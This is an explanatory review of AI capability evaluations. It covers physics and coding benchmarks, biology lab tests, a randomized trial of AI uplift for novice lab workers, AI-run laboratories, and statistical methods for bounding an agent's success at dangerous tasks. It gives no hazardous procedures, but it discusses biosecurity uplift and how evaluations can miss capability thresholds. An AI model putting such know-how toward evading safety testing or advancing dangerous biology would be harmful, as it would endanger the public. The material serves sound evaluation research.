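Models score far higher when a problem is well defined. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physics research. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. With web access and code execution, GPT-6 Astra got 49 final answers right at an average cost of $2.33. Without the web, it got 46 right. Both scores come from one attempt per problem. The physicists initially marked several more of its answers wrong, then found errors in their own solutions.

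These problems take several steps. One asks for a calculation about black holes that resembles a published one but has one fewer dimension. A solver would be expected to find the paper, adapt its equations, write a program to solve them and interpret the output. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used the published formulas without adapting them. If every problem had four such steps, GPT-6 Astra would need about 99.5% accuracy on each step to reach its overall score. So it can reliably chain expert steps, at least when someone has set the goal.

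Grading explains part of the contrast with the 14% in PAPERBENCHX. A physics problem is graded only on its single numerical answer, not on the derivation, while a typical paper in PAPERBENCHX is graded on 38 separate criteria. GPT-6 Astra would probably complete fewer of the physics problems if they had the same kind of checklist. Some of the criteria matter, however, because a project's result is hard to trust if nobody can rerun it.

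The problems also leave out much of a physicist's job. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a solver extends an existing result with known techniques. A physicist must first have a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into something calculable. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original is too hard, and the new problems they suggest tend to dwell on dull details. Chandra and colleagues did not measure either weakness and acknowledge that other researchers' experience may differ. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests more of the job by reconstructing whole projects. The physicists who contribute the projects also write the grading criteria.

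### From written code to released software

Programmers already use AI agents on a large scale, and their output is evidence of how far gains in coding speed lead to finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not, and compared their later activity. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line as the programmer types. The cumulative rise was 140% after developers added interactive agents and 180% after they added autonomous ones.

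The gains were smaller at the stages closer to users. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, projects rose by 50% and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total usage did not grow.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with weak links. After someone writes the code, a team still has to integrate, review and approve it and manage the release, and people do much of that work. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose, for illustration, that the two have equal weight in economists' standard formula. If AI effort rose by 180% while human effort stayed the same, output would rise by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%.

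If this explanation is right, better coding models alone will do little to increase the number of releases. The number could rise quickly when AI also becomes good enough at the steps that people now do, or when companies start to trust it with them. Companies could start to trust it without a new model, and no capability test would detect that change.

Other explanations fit the same figures. A commit has no fixed size, so developers may be saving smaller changes more often. They may also be putting more into each release, starting more experiments that were never meant for the public, or running out of ideas that users want. The flat usage figures suggest that demand is at least part of the explanation. Matching also can't fully rule out that developers took up AI tools just as they were about to do more coding anyway. The study is from May 2026, so it doesn't cover the strongest current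 agents.

Human review is a likely bottleneck, as the title of *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) suggests. The study followed a firm that had ordered its developers to double their output. Such an order also encourages developers to work harder or split one change into two. With only one firm and one order, it is hard to separate those responses from the effect of AI tools.

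Some teams seem to be reviewing less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 points lower, but weighting the changes by contributor removed this gap. Among what the paper calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

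Skipping review removes a slow step but doesn't show that an AI model can do the review. A rise in releases could therefore reflect better agents or lower standards, and the release count alone doesn't show which. The field studies also measure people and AI working together. If few teams let agents work alone, releases might rise by only 30% when agents could already finish some projects without help.

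## Laboratory work and trials with human participants

An agent can write, run and check code entirely on a computer, but a biology experiment also needs a person or machine to handle the materials. A language model might be able to describe the steps of an experiment correctly, help a person complete them, or complete them itself by running laboratory equipment. Evidence for one of these abilities is weak evidence for the others. Written questions test only the first. Researchers have to test the second by comparing people who have access to the model with people who don't, and the third by counting the experiments an automated laboratory finishes without human help.

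### What written tests measure

LAB-Bench, a 2024 collection of biology benchmarks, covers skills such as reading the literature, interpreting figures and understanding protocols (written lab procedures). *K-Bench* (2026) notes that LAB-Bench's successor, LABBench2, asks for free-form answers in more realistic settings. LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA test gives a model a protocol that contains a mistake and asks what change would fix the result. OpenAI reported that its February 2026 model GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on ProtocolQA, compared with 54% for experts. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), every model scored below the experts on every LAB-Bench test except one about finding facts in papers, where a search tool made a large difference. Stronger models have appeared since.

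The Virology Capabilities Test asks about laboratory methods and about experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. This marking makes scores look low. With five statements per question, someone who judged each statement correctly 73% of the time would get about 21% of the questions right. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert score of 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no images, and places its own model, Beam, among the best on that subset. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties by early 2025, according to a METR post.

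The Beam report describes the test as a measure of knowledge, which is different from the ability to carry out a whole project. Each question presents one problem and supplies the relevant facts, whereas someone in a laboratory has to notice the problem first.

Newer written tests come closer to planning a whole experiment, and models do worse on them. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar and Singhal, 2026) collects 149 changes that scientists made to published protocols during real work. A good answer has to fit the procedure's earlier choices and later steps. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available credit, and the other eight models between 34.1% and 47.1%.

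*Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (2026) shows more directly how performance on details can differ from performance on the whole. Ten AI systems each reconstructed ten common protocols for reading DNA. Only 8 of the 100 reconstructions contained an error about the direction of a DNA strand, but all 100 contained errors in how the steps fitted together. Any departure from the reference version counted as an error, so some may have been harmless, and one early error can cause several later ones. Still, a tester who checked only strand direction would have concluded that the systems rarely made mistakes.

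Agents are also weak at choosing the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a company's small test unrelated to LAB-Bench, gave agents the records a real laboratory had at 20 decision points and asked what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge they needed, so much of the difficulty seems to be using it at the right moment. The scores are low partly by design, because the company reworked any task that an AI solver found trivial.

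### What happens between the plan and the result

A correct laboratory plan can still fail, because the person carrying it out has to find the right materials, handle them accurately, do each step on time, and recognize when something has gone wrong. Replacing a spoiled sample may take days, while a programmer who breaks a file can restore it from a backup. An error can also stay hidden until a much later measurement. These delays limit how often anyone can try again within a fixed period, so recovering from errors helps less than it does in software.

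Researchers often call the missing skill tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to write down. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term covers very different skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. If they are right, an evaluator could learn little about a whole workflow from a single test of "hands-on skill", because the workflow might need only basic techniques or might depend on diagnosing unfamiliar failures.

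*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), another test of written plans, acknowledges that it does not measure whether a model improves laboratory results. Measuring that requires an experiment with people.

### A trial with 153 novices

The largest such experiment is a randomized controlled trial by Active Site, a research nonprofit, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet with the best language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The developers' biological safety filters were off, so refusals by those filters do not explain the results.

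The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Each participant worked alone in an equipped laboratory. The researchers gave participants a goal for every task but no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

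The first of the five tasks was a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid (micropipetting). The three core tasks were growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The last task was measuring an amount of RNA. Together, the five tasks safely modeled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Before the trial, the researchers registered its main outcome as success at all three core tasks.

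Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates on the separate tasks.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

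Five people in the internet group and four in the language-model group completed all three core tasks. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. None of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant either, with cell culture the closest (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was larger (80% against 63%) and significant, but this comparison is less reliable because it excludes everyone who dropped out.

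The main outcome also only approximates end-to-end success, because Hong and colleagues deliberately kept the tasks separate, partly for safety. For virus production, for example, participants received the DNA they needed and did not have to use what they had made in the cloning task, so a mistake in one task could not spoil the materials for the next. Nobody had to obtain supplies or set up a laboratory. The 5% and 7% are the shares of people who passed three separate tests, and fewer would presumably have completed a continuous project.

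### Why a rare success can hide a real gain

Hong and colleagues assumed that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the language-model group would complete the core tasks, and chose the number of participants to detect a difference of that size. The actual rates were so low that one or two lucky people could change the result. At those rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

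Suppose the models had raised success on each core task by a fifth and these gains multiplied. The share of people completing all the core tasks would then rise by 73%, from 6.6% to 11.4%. In a group of 77, that is about nine people instead of five. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a trial would need roughly 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as Active Site had.

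The product rule, which multiplies the success rates of the tasks, would have underestimated how many participants completed the core. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could start virus production, so anyone who passed both virus production and cloning had completed the core. If success on those two tasks were independent, about two people in each group would have passed both, but five did in one group and four in the other. The same people tended to succeed at both tasks, probably because some were more capable or more persistent than others.

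Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, even though slightly fewer people in the language-model group had completed them. This estimate is above 1 because the model also uses results from the other tasks, which is reasonable but depends on the tasks being similar. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates.

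The results for partial progress point in the same direction. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is much weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would provide, because anyone who reaches a late step must have completed the earlier ones. In cell culture, the language-model group also succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

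The result surprised many experts. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without language models and 27% with them, a ratio of 2.25. They badly misjudged how hard the tasks were, but the ratio they expected is within the trial's interval, so the result does not clearly contradict their prediction of how much the models would help. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but much weaker evidence that the models made no difference.

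### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

The pattern across tasks doesn't fit very well with blaming the participants' lack of practical skill, although language models' strong benchmark scores at the time make that explanation natural. The language-model group had its largest lead in cell culture, which depends heavily on careful handling and judging cells by eye. It did slightly worse in cloning, which includes a good deal of work that people can do on a computer.

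Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They focused on the choice of materials and method in the cloning task, a decision that needs no laboratory skill. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people in the language-model group had requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so most of the failures appeared to happen during the laboratory work.

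But many of those 56 had requested several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Of the 77, 60 requested any materials, 33 used the right ones in their last attempt, and 29 of those 33 also used a suitable method. The 12 who succeeded were therefore 41% of those with a workable plan, about twice the 21% calculated from the original count of 56. The models had often given wrong advice.

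If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the cloning task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, since those who planned well may also have been better at lab work. But it illustrates how correcting one component could produce a large gain in the later stages. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, and they think more benefit could be found in new trials.

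Hong and colleagues suggest another explanation, that novices did not use the models as well as they could have. A novice may not recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. About 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. But people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have helped much.

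### Newer models and trials on computers

Participants in the trial got GPT-5 only for the last part of the study, and current models are several generations newer. No published trial seems to have repeated it with 2026 models, and Rodriguez and colleagues described such trials as future work in November. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory found a slight benefit in a laboratory, but it had ten participants, too few to support a firm conclusion.

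The strongest contrary result comes from work done entirely on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. According to the review, the contrast with Active Site's trial suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

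That is plausible, but one ratio compares the accuracy of answers and the other compares finished physical products, and the trials used different people, models and tasks. A model that answers a question well can also raise a novice's score simply because the novice copies its answer. In the computer-based trial, models working alone often outscored the novices they were helping. A model's own score is therefore an unreliable estimate of how well a person will do with its help, even on tasks that involve no physical work.

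Tests of the newest models do not suggest a sudden change in biology like the one in cybersecurity. The biosecurity organization SecureBio had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model whose scores had risen on some benchmarks but not others, with no distinct step change. This is somewhat reassuring, but the results from mid-2025 show that benchmark scores are only loosely connected to laboratory results, so flat scores can't rule out a change in how much the model would help someone in the laboratory.

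### Longer workflows in system cards

A system card describes a developer's tests and safeguards for a new model. The biology tests in these cards are mostly short. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a troubleshooting benchmark, questions about virology and several prediction tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates tests for "High" biological capability from tests for "Critical" capability. No set of short questions can establish that a model can complete a full production cycle alone, which is the condition for Critical capability.

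Developers have begun to add longer tests. One by Sequitur Research measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can do by itself. According to *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the model had to plan genetic changes to three harmless organisms and then design checks on its own results. In another test, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI calls these tests exploratory, so presumably no single score on them decides the model's level.

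Other tests have a pass mark, which a developer can base on expert performance, as OpenAI does on ProtocolQA, or set in advance as a fixed score. Averaging scores across the stages of a long workflow can be misleading. If the pass mark for a ten-stage workflow is an average of 80%, a model that scores 100% on eight stages and 0% on two passes but can never finish the workflow. A model that scores 79% on every stage fails, even though it would finish about 9% of the time if the stages were independent.

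Developers also run trials in which people write plans with and without a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes one with biologists who had PhD-level training. Those with the model earned an average of 64% of the available credit, compared with 37% for those without it. Even so, no plan was fully workable. There was a similar gap between partial credit and finished projects when agents did AI research.

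The result of such a trial is often a ratio, in this case about 1.7. How hard it is to reach a pass mark based on a ratio depends on how well the control group does. If people score 37% without a model, even perfect scores with one would give a ratio of only 2.7. In Active Site's trial, where 6.6% succeeded without a model, the ratio could in principle reach 15. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold gain in a future repeat of that trial with a doubling of the risk of a human-caused outbreak. A third of novices would have to succeed for the repeat to show that gain. A pass mark of a fivefold gain would be impossible to reach in a planning trial with a control score of 37%.

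### Laboratories run by AI agents

If a robot does the physical work, the user's manual skill matters less. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote the control programs for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. The complete workflow succeeded in all three runs. These results show that the model could do the task, but they are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 29%.

The model did better on the real robot than in simulation. In the simulated tests, it did not always check its own programs, although it had the software to do so. For the real runs, the researchers showed it each error message until the program worked, and it usually corrected an error on the first try. This feedback apparently caused the improvement. A scaffold could automate this process, so the simulated scores probably understated what the model could achieve with better software around it.

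At AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a plan and coordinate the instruments that carry it out. In one demonstration, the laboratory stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, with no living cells or animals.

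In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a robot and its instruments. Humans designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged whether each criterion had been met. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* mentions early cases in which AI directs the design of experiments while people do all the physical work. These people are usually trained scientists, so their success does not mean a novice would succeed with the same model.

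None of these systems has shown end-to-end success in the strict sense, because people helped along the way. How much that matters depends on the kind of help. A laboratory could hire someone with little knowledge to refill a tray, but working out why an instrument has failed, or whether a strange result is real, may take the expertise that the automation was supposed to replace. Readers can't tell which kind of help a system needed unless its published success rate comes with a record of each human intervention.

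Simulations leave out many of these problems. *LabVLA* (2026) trains a model to turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, and tests it on simulated laboratory procedures. The paper warns that real laboratories add equipment that drifts out of adjustment, materials that vary between batches, contamination and unexpected failures. It describes a substantial gap between its scores and a system that people could trust with a real experiment.

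## Estimating whole-task success from tests of the parts

So few novices completed the core tasks in Active Site's trial that one or two lucky people could have changed the result. Success can be rarer still when an AI agent attempts a long task alone. If an agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, there is a 99% chance that ten full runs will all fail. Ten failures are also weak evidence that the success rate is low, because an agent that succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten times in a row about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without a success, and each run may take hours.

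*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) proposed two methods that need far fewer runs. The milestone method multiplies the success rates of the parts. Expert best-of-N measures how much human guidance a run needs and converts that into a probability.

### Multiplying from milestone to milestone

For the milestone method, a tester divides a task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order. The tester then prepares the situation the agent would be in after each milestone, starts the agent there several times, and counts how often it reaches the next one. With four milestones, the estimate is

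P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × P(M₃ | M₂) × P(M₄ | M₃)

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance of reaching the second milestone from the first.

Suppose an agent has to find a dataset, write a program to analyse it, get the program to run and report the right figure. If its chances of passing these milestones are 50%, 20%, 10% and 10%, it completes the whole task 0.1% of the time. With 100 attempts at each milestone, the tester should see about 50, 20, 10 and 10 successes, and multiplying the four observed success rates gives an estimate that is typically off by about half its value. A hundred complete runs would involve roughly as much work and would have about a 90% chance of producing no successes.

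*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that if all the milestones are necessary, this estimate never has a higher variance than one from the same number of complete runs. Variance measures how much an estimate would vary if the tester repeated the whole exercise. In the example, the milestone estimate's variance is about 40 times lower. Milestones also show where an agent gets stuck, which a series of failed complete runs may not.

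Small samples are still a problem. With only ten attempts at each milestone, the agent in the example has a 62% chance of failing every attempt at one or more milestones, which would make the product zero. Phuong and colleagues avoid this by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. Ten failures in ten attempts then give an average estimated success rate of one in 12 for that milestone instead of zero.

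### Measuring an expert's help

If an agent can't get past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues use expert best-of-N. At each step, the model generates N possible next actions, and the tester ranks them from most to least probable, using the probabilities the model assigned them. An expert then picks the first action on the list that seems likely to make progress. If that action is in position i, they multiply the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. They also express this penalty as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, where each bit halves the estimate.

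Suppose the agent in the four-milestone example needs one action per milestone, and the expert takes the top-ranked action three times and the third-ranked action once. The estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2 = 1/96, or about 1%, which corresponds to 6.6 bits of help.

The formula halves the estimate at each step, even when the expert accepts the model's first choice and all the alternatives would also have worked. An agent that needed no help over 20 steps would get an estimate of about one in a million. Højmark and colleagues argue that no better conversion from bits to probabilities can fully fix this. If someone adds trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a line of text, each step adds at least one bit but hardly changes the success rate. Eventually the easy task has the same score as a hard one, so any formula based on the score would give both tasks the same probability.

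### How the estimates compared with complete runs

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten short computer tasks with two to eight milestones, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, both now very old models. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each milestone. The table shows six of the tasks. Measured success is the share of complete runs that ended with the right answer.

| Task | Measured success | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
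|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly doubling a number | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Analysing food sales | 95% | 77% | 5.5% |
| Calculating quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Following clues through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Calculating with a Fibonacci number | 29% | 25% | 1.7% |
| Changing a program twice | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The expert estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the measured rates. They were too low even though Højmark and colleagues left failed runs out of the average, which can only have raised it. On the doubling task, the formula gives the estimate of 0.4% if the expert accepts the top action eight times in a row.

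The milestone estimates were much closer, but on seven of the ten tasks the measured rate was above the upper end of the estimate's 97.5% interval. Two of these were near misses (in one, the measured rate was 76% and the upper end was 75.3%), and each measured rate comes from only 100 runs. The errors on the freon, food and folder tasks are too large for chance to explain.

Højmark and colleagues then counted a complete run as a success only if the agent had also submitted every milestone correctly and in order. Under this rule, the intervals contained the measured success rate for nine of the ten tasks. Multiplying the milestone success rates therefore works reasonably well when an agent can finish the task only by completing every milestone in order. On the freon task, 91 runs ended with the right answer, but only 58 satisfied the stricter rule, and the milestone method does not count the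 other 33 as successes.

An agent can complete a task without following the tester's list of milestones if it reaches them in another order, skips one or uses a method the tester did not foresee. In a large program with several bugs, for example, it may not matter which one the agent fixes first. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks in which each part depends on the one before, so they expect the bias to be larger for open-ended work. Similarly, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack despite scoring zero on the last stage of an exploitation benchmark, so it is risky to assume that a component is essential.

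Prepared starting points can bias the estimate in either direction. Phuong and colleagues used human-written solutions to the earlier milestones. Starting from an expert's tidy work may be easier than continuing from the agent's own, which would make the estimate too high. But a human's files may also confuse an agent that would have organized the work differently. Højmark and colleagues started most attempts from the model's own successful runs, which isn't possible if the model has never reached the milestone. If successes cluster in the same runs, multiplying success rates measured from an expert's starting points underestimates whole-task success.

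A milestone estimate is therefore more useful for tracking progress than for setting an upper limit on what an agent can do. For a dangerous task, underestimating an agent's ability is worse than overestimating it.

### What a record of zero successes supports

An agent often fails every attempt at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues ran Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra without guidance on a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", ten times from each starting point, and neither model reached the next milestone. They reported an upper limit of less than one in 2,700 on the chance of success in a single complete trial.

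But a user can attempt the task many times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines what we can conclude about a whole campaign of attempts from such a record, which the paper calls a clean sheet. The answer depends mostly on how much progress a failure erases.

Suppose a task has k milestones and an agent passes each with a small probability p. It makes B attempts in total, where one attempt means one try at one milestone. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs k successes in a row. Such a streak could begin at almost any of the B attempts and has probability pᵏ each time, so the chance of finishing is about

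B × pᵏ

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only k successes anywhere among the B attempts. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed, where k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1, so the chance of finishing is about

(Bp)ᵏ / k!

Both approximations hold when B is large and finishing is still unlikely. With four milestones, a 0.1% chance of passing each and 100 attempts, the risk of finishing is about one in ten billion if failure erases everything and about four in a million if progress is kept. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk when failure erases everything, but multiplies it by 16 when progress is kept.

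Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this reasoning to the Gemini record of four milestones with ten failures each. They asked how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If all four success rates were equal, the highest rate compatible with 40 straight failures would be 8.8%, since 0.912⁴⁰ is 2.5%. At that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600. In B attempts, such a streak can start in B − 3 places, so its chance is at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴, which stays below 1% up to B = 169. A longer computer calculation raises this limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit from the same record is only 10 attempts.

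The table shows how these numbers change when one condition changes at a time. The middle column uses the simpler analytic bound.

| Record and risk limit | Attempts if failure erases everything | Attempts if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 milestones, 10 failures each, 1% | 169 | 10 |
| 20 failures each | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 failures each | 37,061 | 37 |
| 3 milestones | 8 | 4 |
| 6 milestones | 222,455 | 31 |
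| Risk limit of 0.1% | 19 | 6 |

Extra testing helps much more if failure erases all progress, because halving the highest plausible success rate cuts its fourth power by a factor of 16. If the agent keeps its progress, doubling the testing doesn't quite double the number of attempts that the tests can support. The gap grows with the number of attempts. To support a million attempts at a four-milestone task with a risk of at most one in 10,000, a tester would need about 1,200 failures if progress is lost and about 16 million if it is kept.

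Many real tasks fall between those where a mistake loses all progress and those where it loses none, because checkpoints save some of the work. An agent that makes many attempts will nearly always get through a short stretch between checkpoints eventually, so testers learn most from the long stretches. Software work is probably closer to losing no progress, because agents can often save files and return to them. A laboratory procedure in which one mistake spoils the sample is closer to losing all of it.

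### The assumption that the test doesn't check

All of these limits depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. Under this assumption, an agent in real use is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was from the prepared starting point, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. The test itself provides no evidence for this. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its earlier attempts, or if its own route leaves it in an easier position than the one the tester prepared. The limits also assume that no other route to the goal exists. The milestone estimates in Højmark and colleagues' experiment went wrong because that assumption was false.

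A shared cause of success can also make the limits far too low. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe a two-milestone task in which a hidden condition determines whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds or every attempt fails. If the condition is favourable in 5% of campaigns, each milestone tested in a separate campaign has a 5% success rate. Multiplying these rates gives 0.25%, but the true chance of finishing the task is 5%. The hidden condition could be a phrasing of the request that happens to suit the model.

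They cite a result by Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) that shows how much the limit depends on this assumption. With the assumption, 40 failures spread over four milestones support a limit of one in 16,600 for a single run. If successes at different milestones can depend on one another in any way, the same failures support a limit of about 9%, roughly what 40 failed complete runs would support.

The failures may also share a cause. Zhao thinks the most plausible reason for runs in an agent evaluation not to be independent is that they were launched together, since they then use the same infrastructure and the model may produce nearly identical text each time. Ten failures caused by one broken tool are hardly more informative than one failure. Launching the runs in separate batches helps with temporary faults, but not with a flaw in the scaffold that affects every batch. If there is such a flaw,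 a result of zero successes could stop being valid after a small repair to the scaffold.

### When tests lag behind the models

Even a good estimate comes too late if nobody has built a test for the capability in question. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model this delay. They place systems on a single scale of danger from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. Evaluators know only the highest level that any test has detected, so their estimate is a lower limit. If the tests have a constant sensitivity r and a system is d levels past the threshold, the chance that the evaluators know it has crossed is

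1 − e^(−r × d)

They detect a system one level past the threshold 86% of the time when r = 2, but only 39% of the time when r = 0.5.

Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. If systems advance by one level per period, the more sensitive tests detect that a system has crossed the threshold after an average delay of 0.5 periods, and the less sensitive ones after 1.5. The less sensitive tests miss the crossing a little under 10% of the time, or 40% if evaluators haven't built many tests above level 6. If the threshold lies above the level where tests become sparse, even the set that was more sensitive at lower levels misses the crossing more than 80% of the time.

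These numbers are illustrative, and the model leaves out false alarms. It also assumes that evaluators can rank tests by severity, which may be hard because Irregular's difficulty labels matched its FrontierCyber results poorly. Still, the model shows why a jump is awkward for evaluators who build tests only slightly beyond current systems. A new system that advances three levels at once may pass every test they have, and they will know only that it is at least as dangerous as their hardest test can detect.

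### Predicting agents from simpler benchmarks

Agent evaluations are expensive, so researchers also try to predict their results from cheap tests of separate skills. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) gathered the scores of 14 models on 19 simple benchmarks and four agent benchmarks. For each agent benchmark, it selected the 100 simple questions that best tracked models' scores and fitted a weighted sum of the answers. It left out one model at a time and predicted that model's score from the other 13. The predictions were off by 3.8 percentage points on average and put pairs of models in the right order 84% of the time, at less than 1% of the cost of a full agent evaluation.

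The selected questions may not test the skills that the agent uses. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix reported bugs in software and contains only text, yet 65 of the 100 questions selected for it tested image understanding. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already handle the direct coding questions, so these no longer separated strong models from weak ones, while the image questions did. Selecting questions this way is reasonable for ranking similar models, but a correlation with image puzzles gives little reason to expect accurate predictions of how a model will perform when it has just gained a coding skill it lacked.

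Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow when a new model differs from the ones used to fit the formula. A model that makes a jump is likely to differ from them. If all the earlier models scored zero on a task, the formula would have no variation to fit and would predict zero for the next model too.

The ADeLe Team raises a related objection to statistical methods that infer a few underlying abilities from differences between models. If every current model has a skill, or none does, the skill explains none of the differences and the method can't detect it. The team instead defines 18 capabilities in advance, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. It rates how much of each capability a question demands, then compares those demands with a model's profile across the same capabilities.

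The method predicted which questions from unseen tasks each of 15 models would answer correctly, with an average score of about 0.80. The score is the chance that the method assigns a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, and guessing would score 0.5. The method dates from March 2025, and the team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since. It is unclear whether rating demands separately would capture the difficulty of coordinating them over a long task.

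Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict success on individual coding tasks. They give each model an ability a, each scaffold an ability s and each task a difficulty d:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + s − d)))

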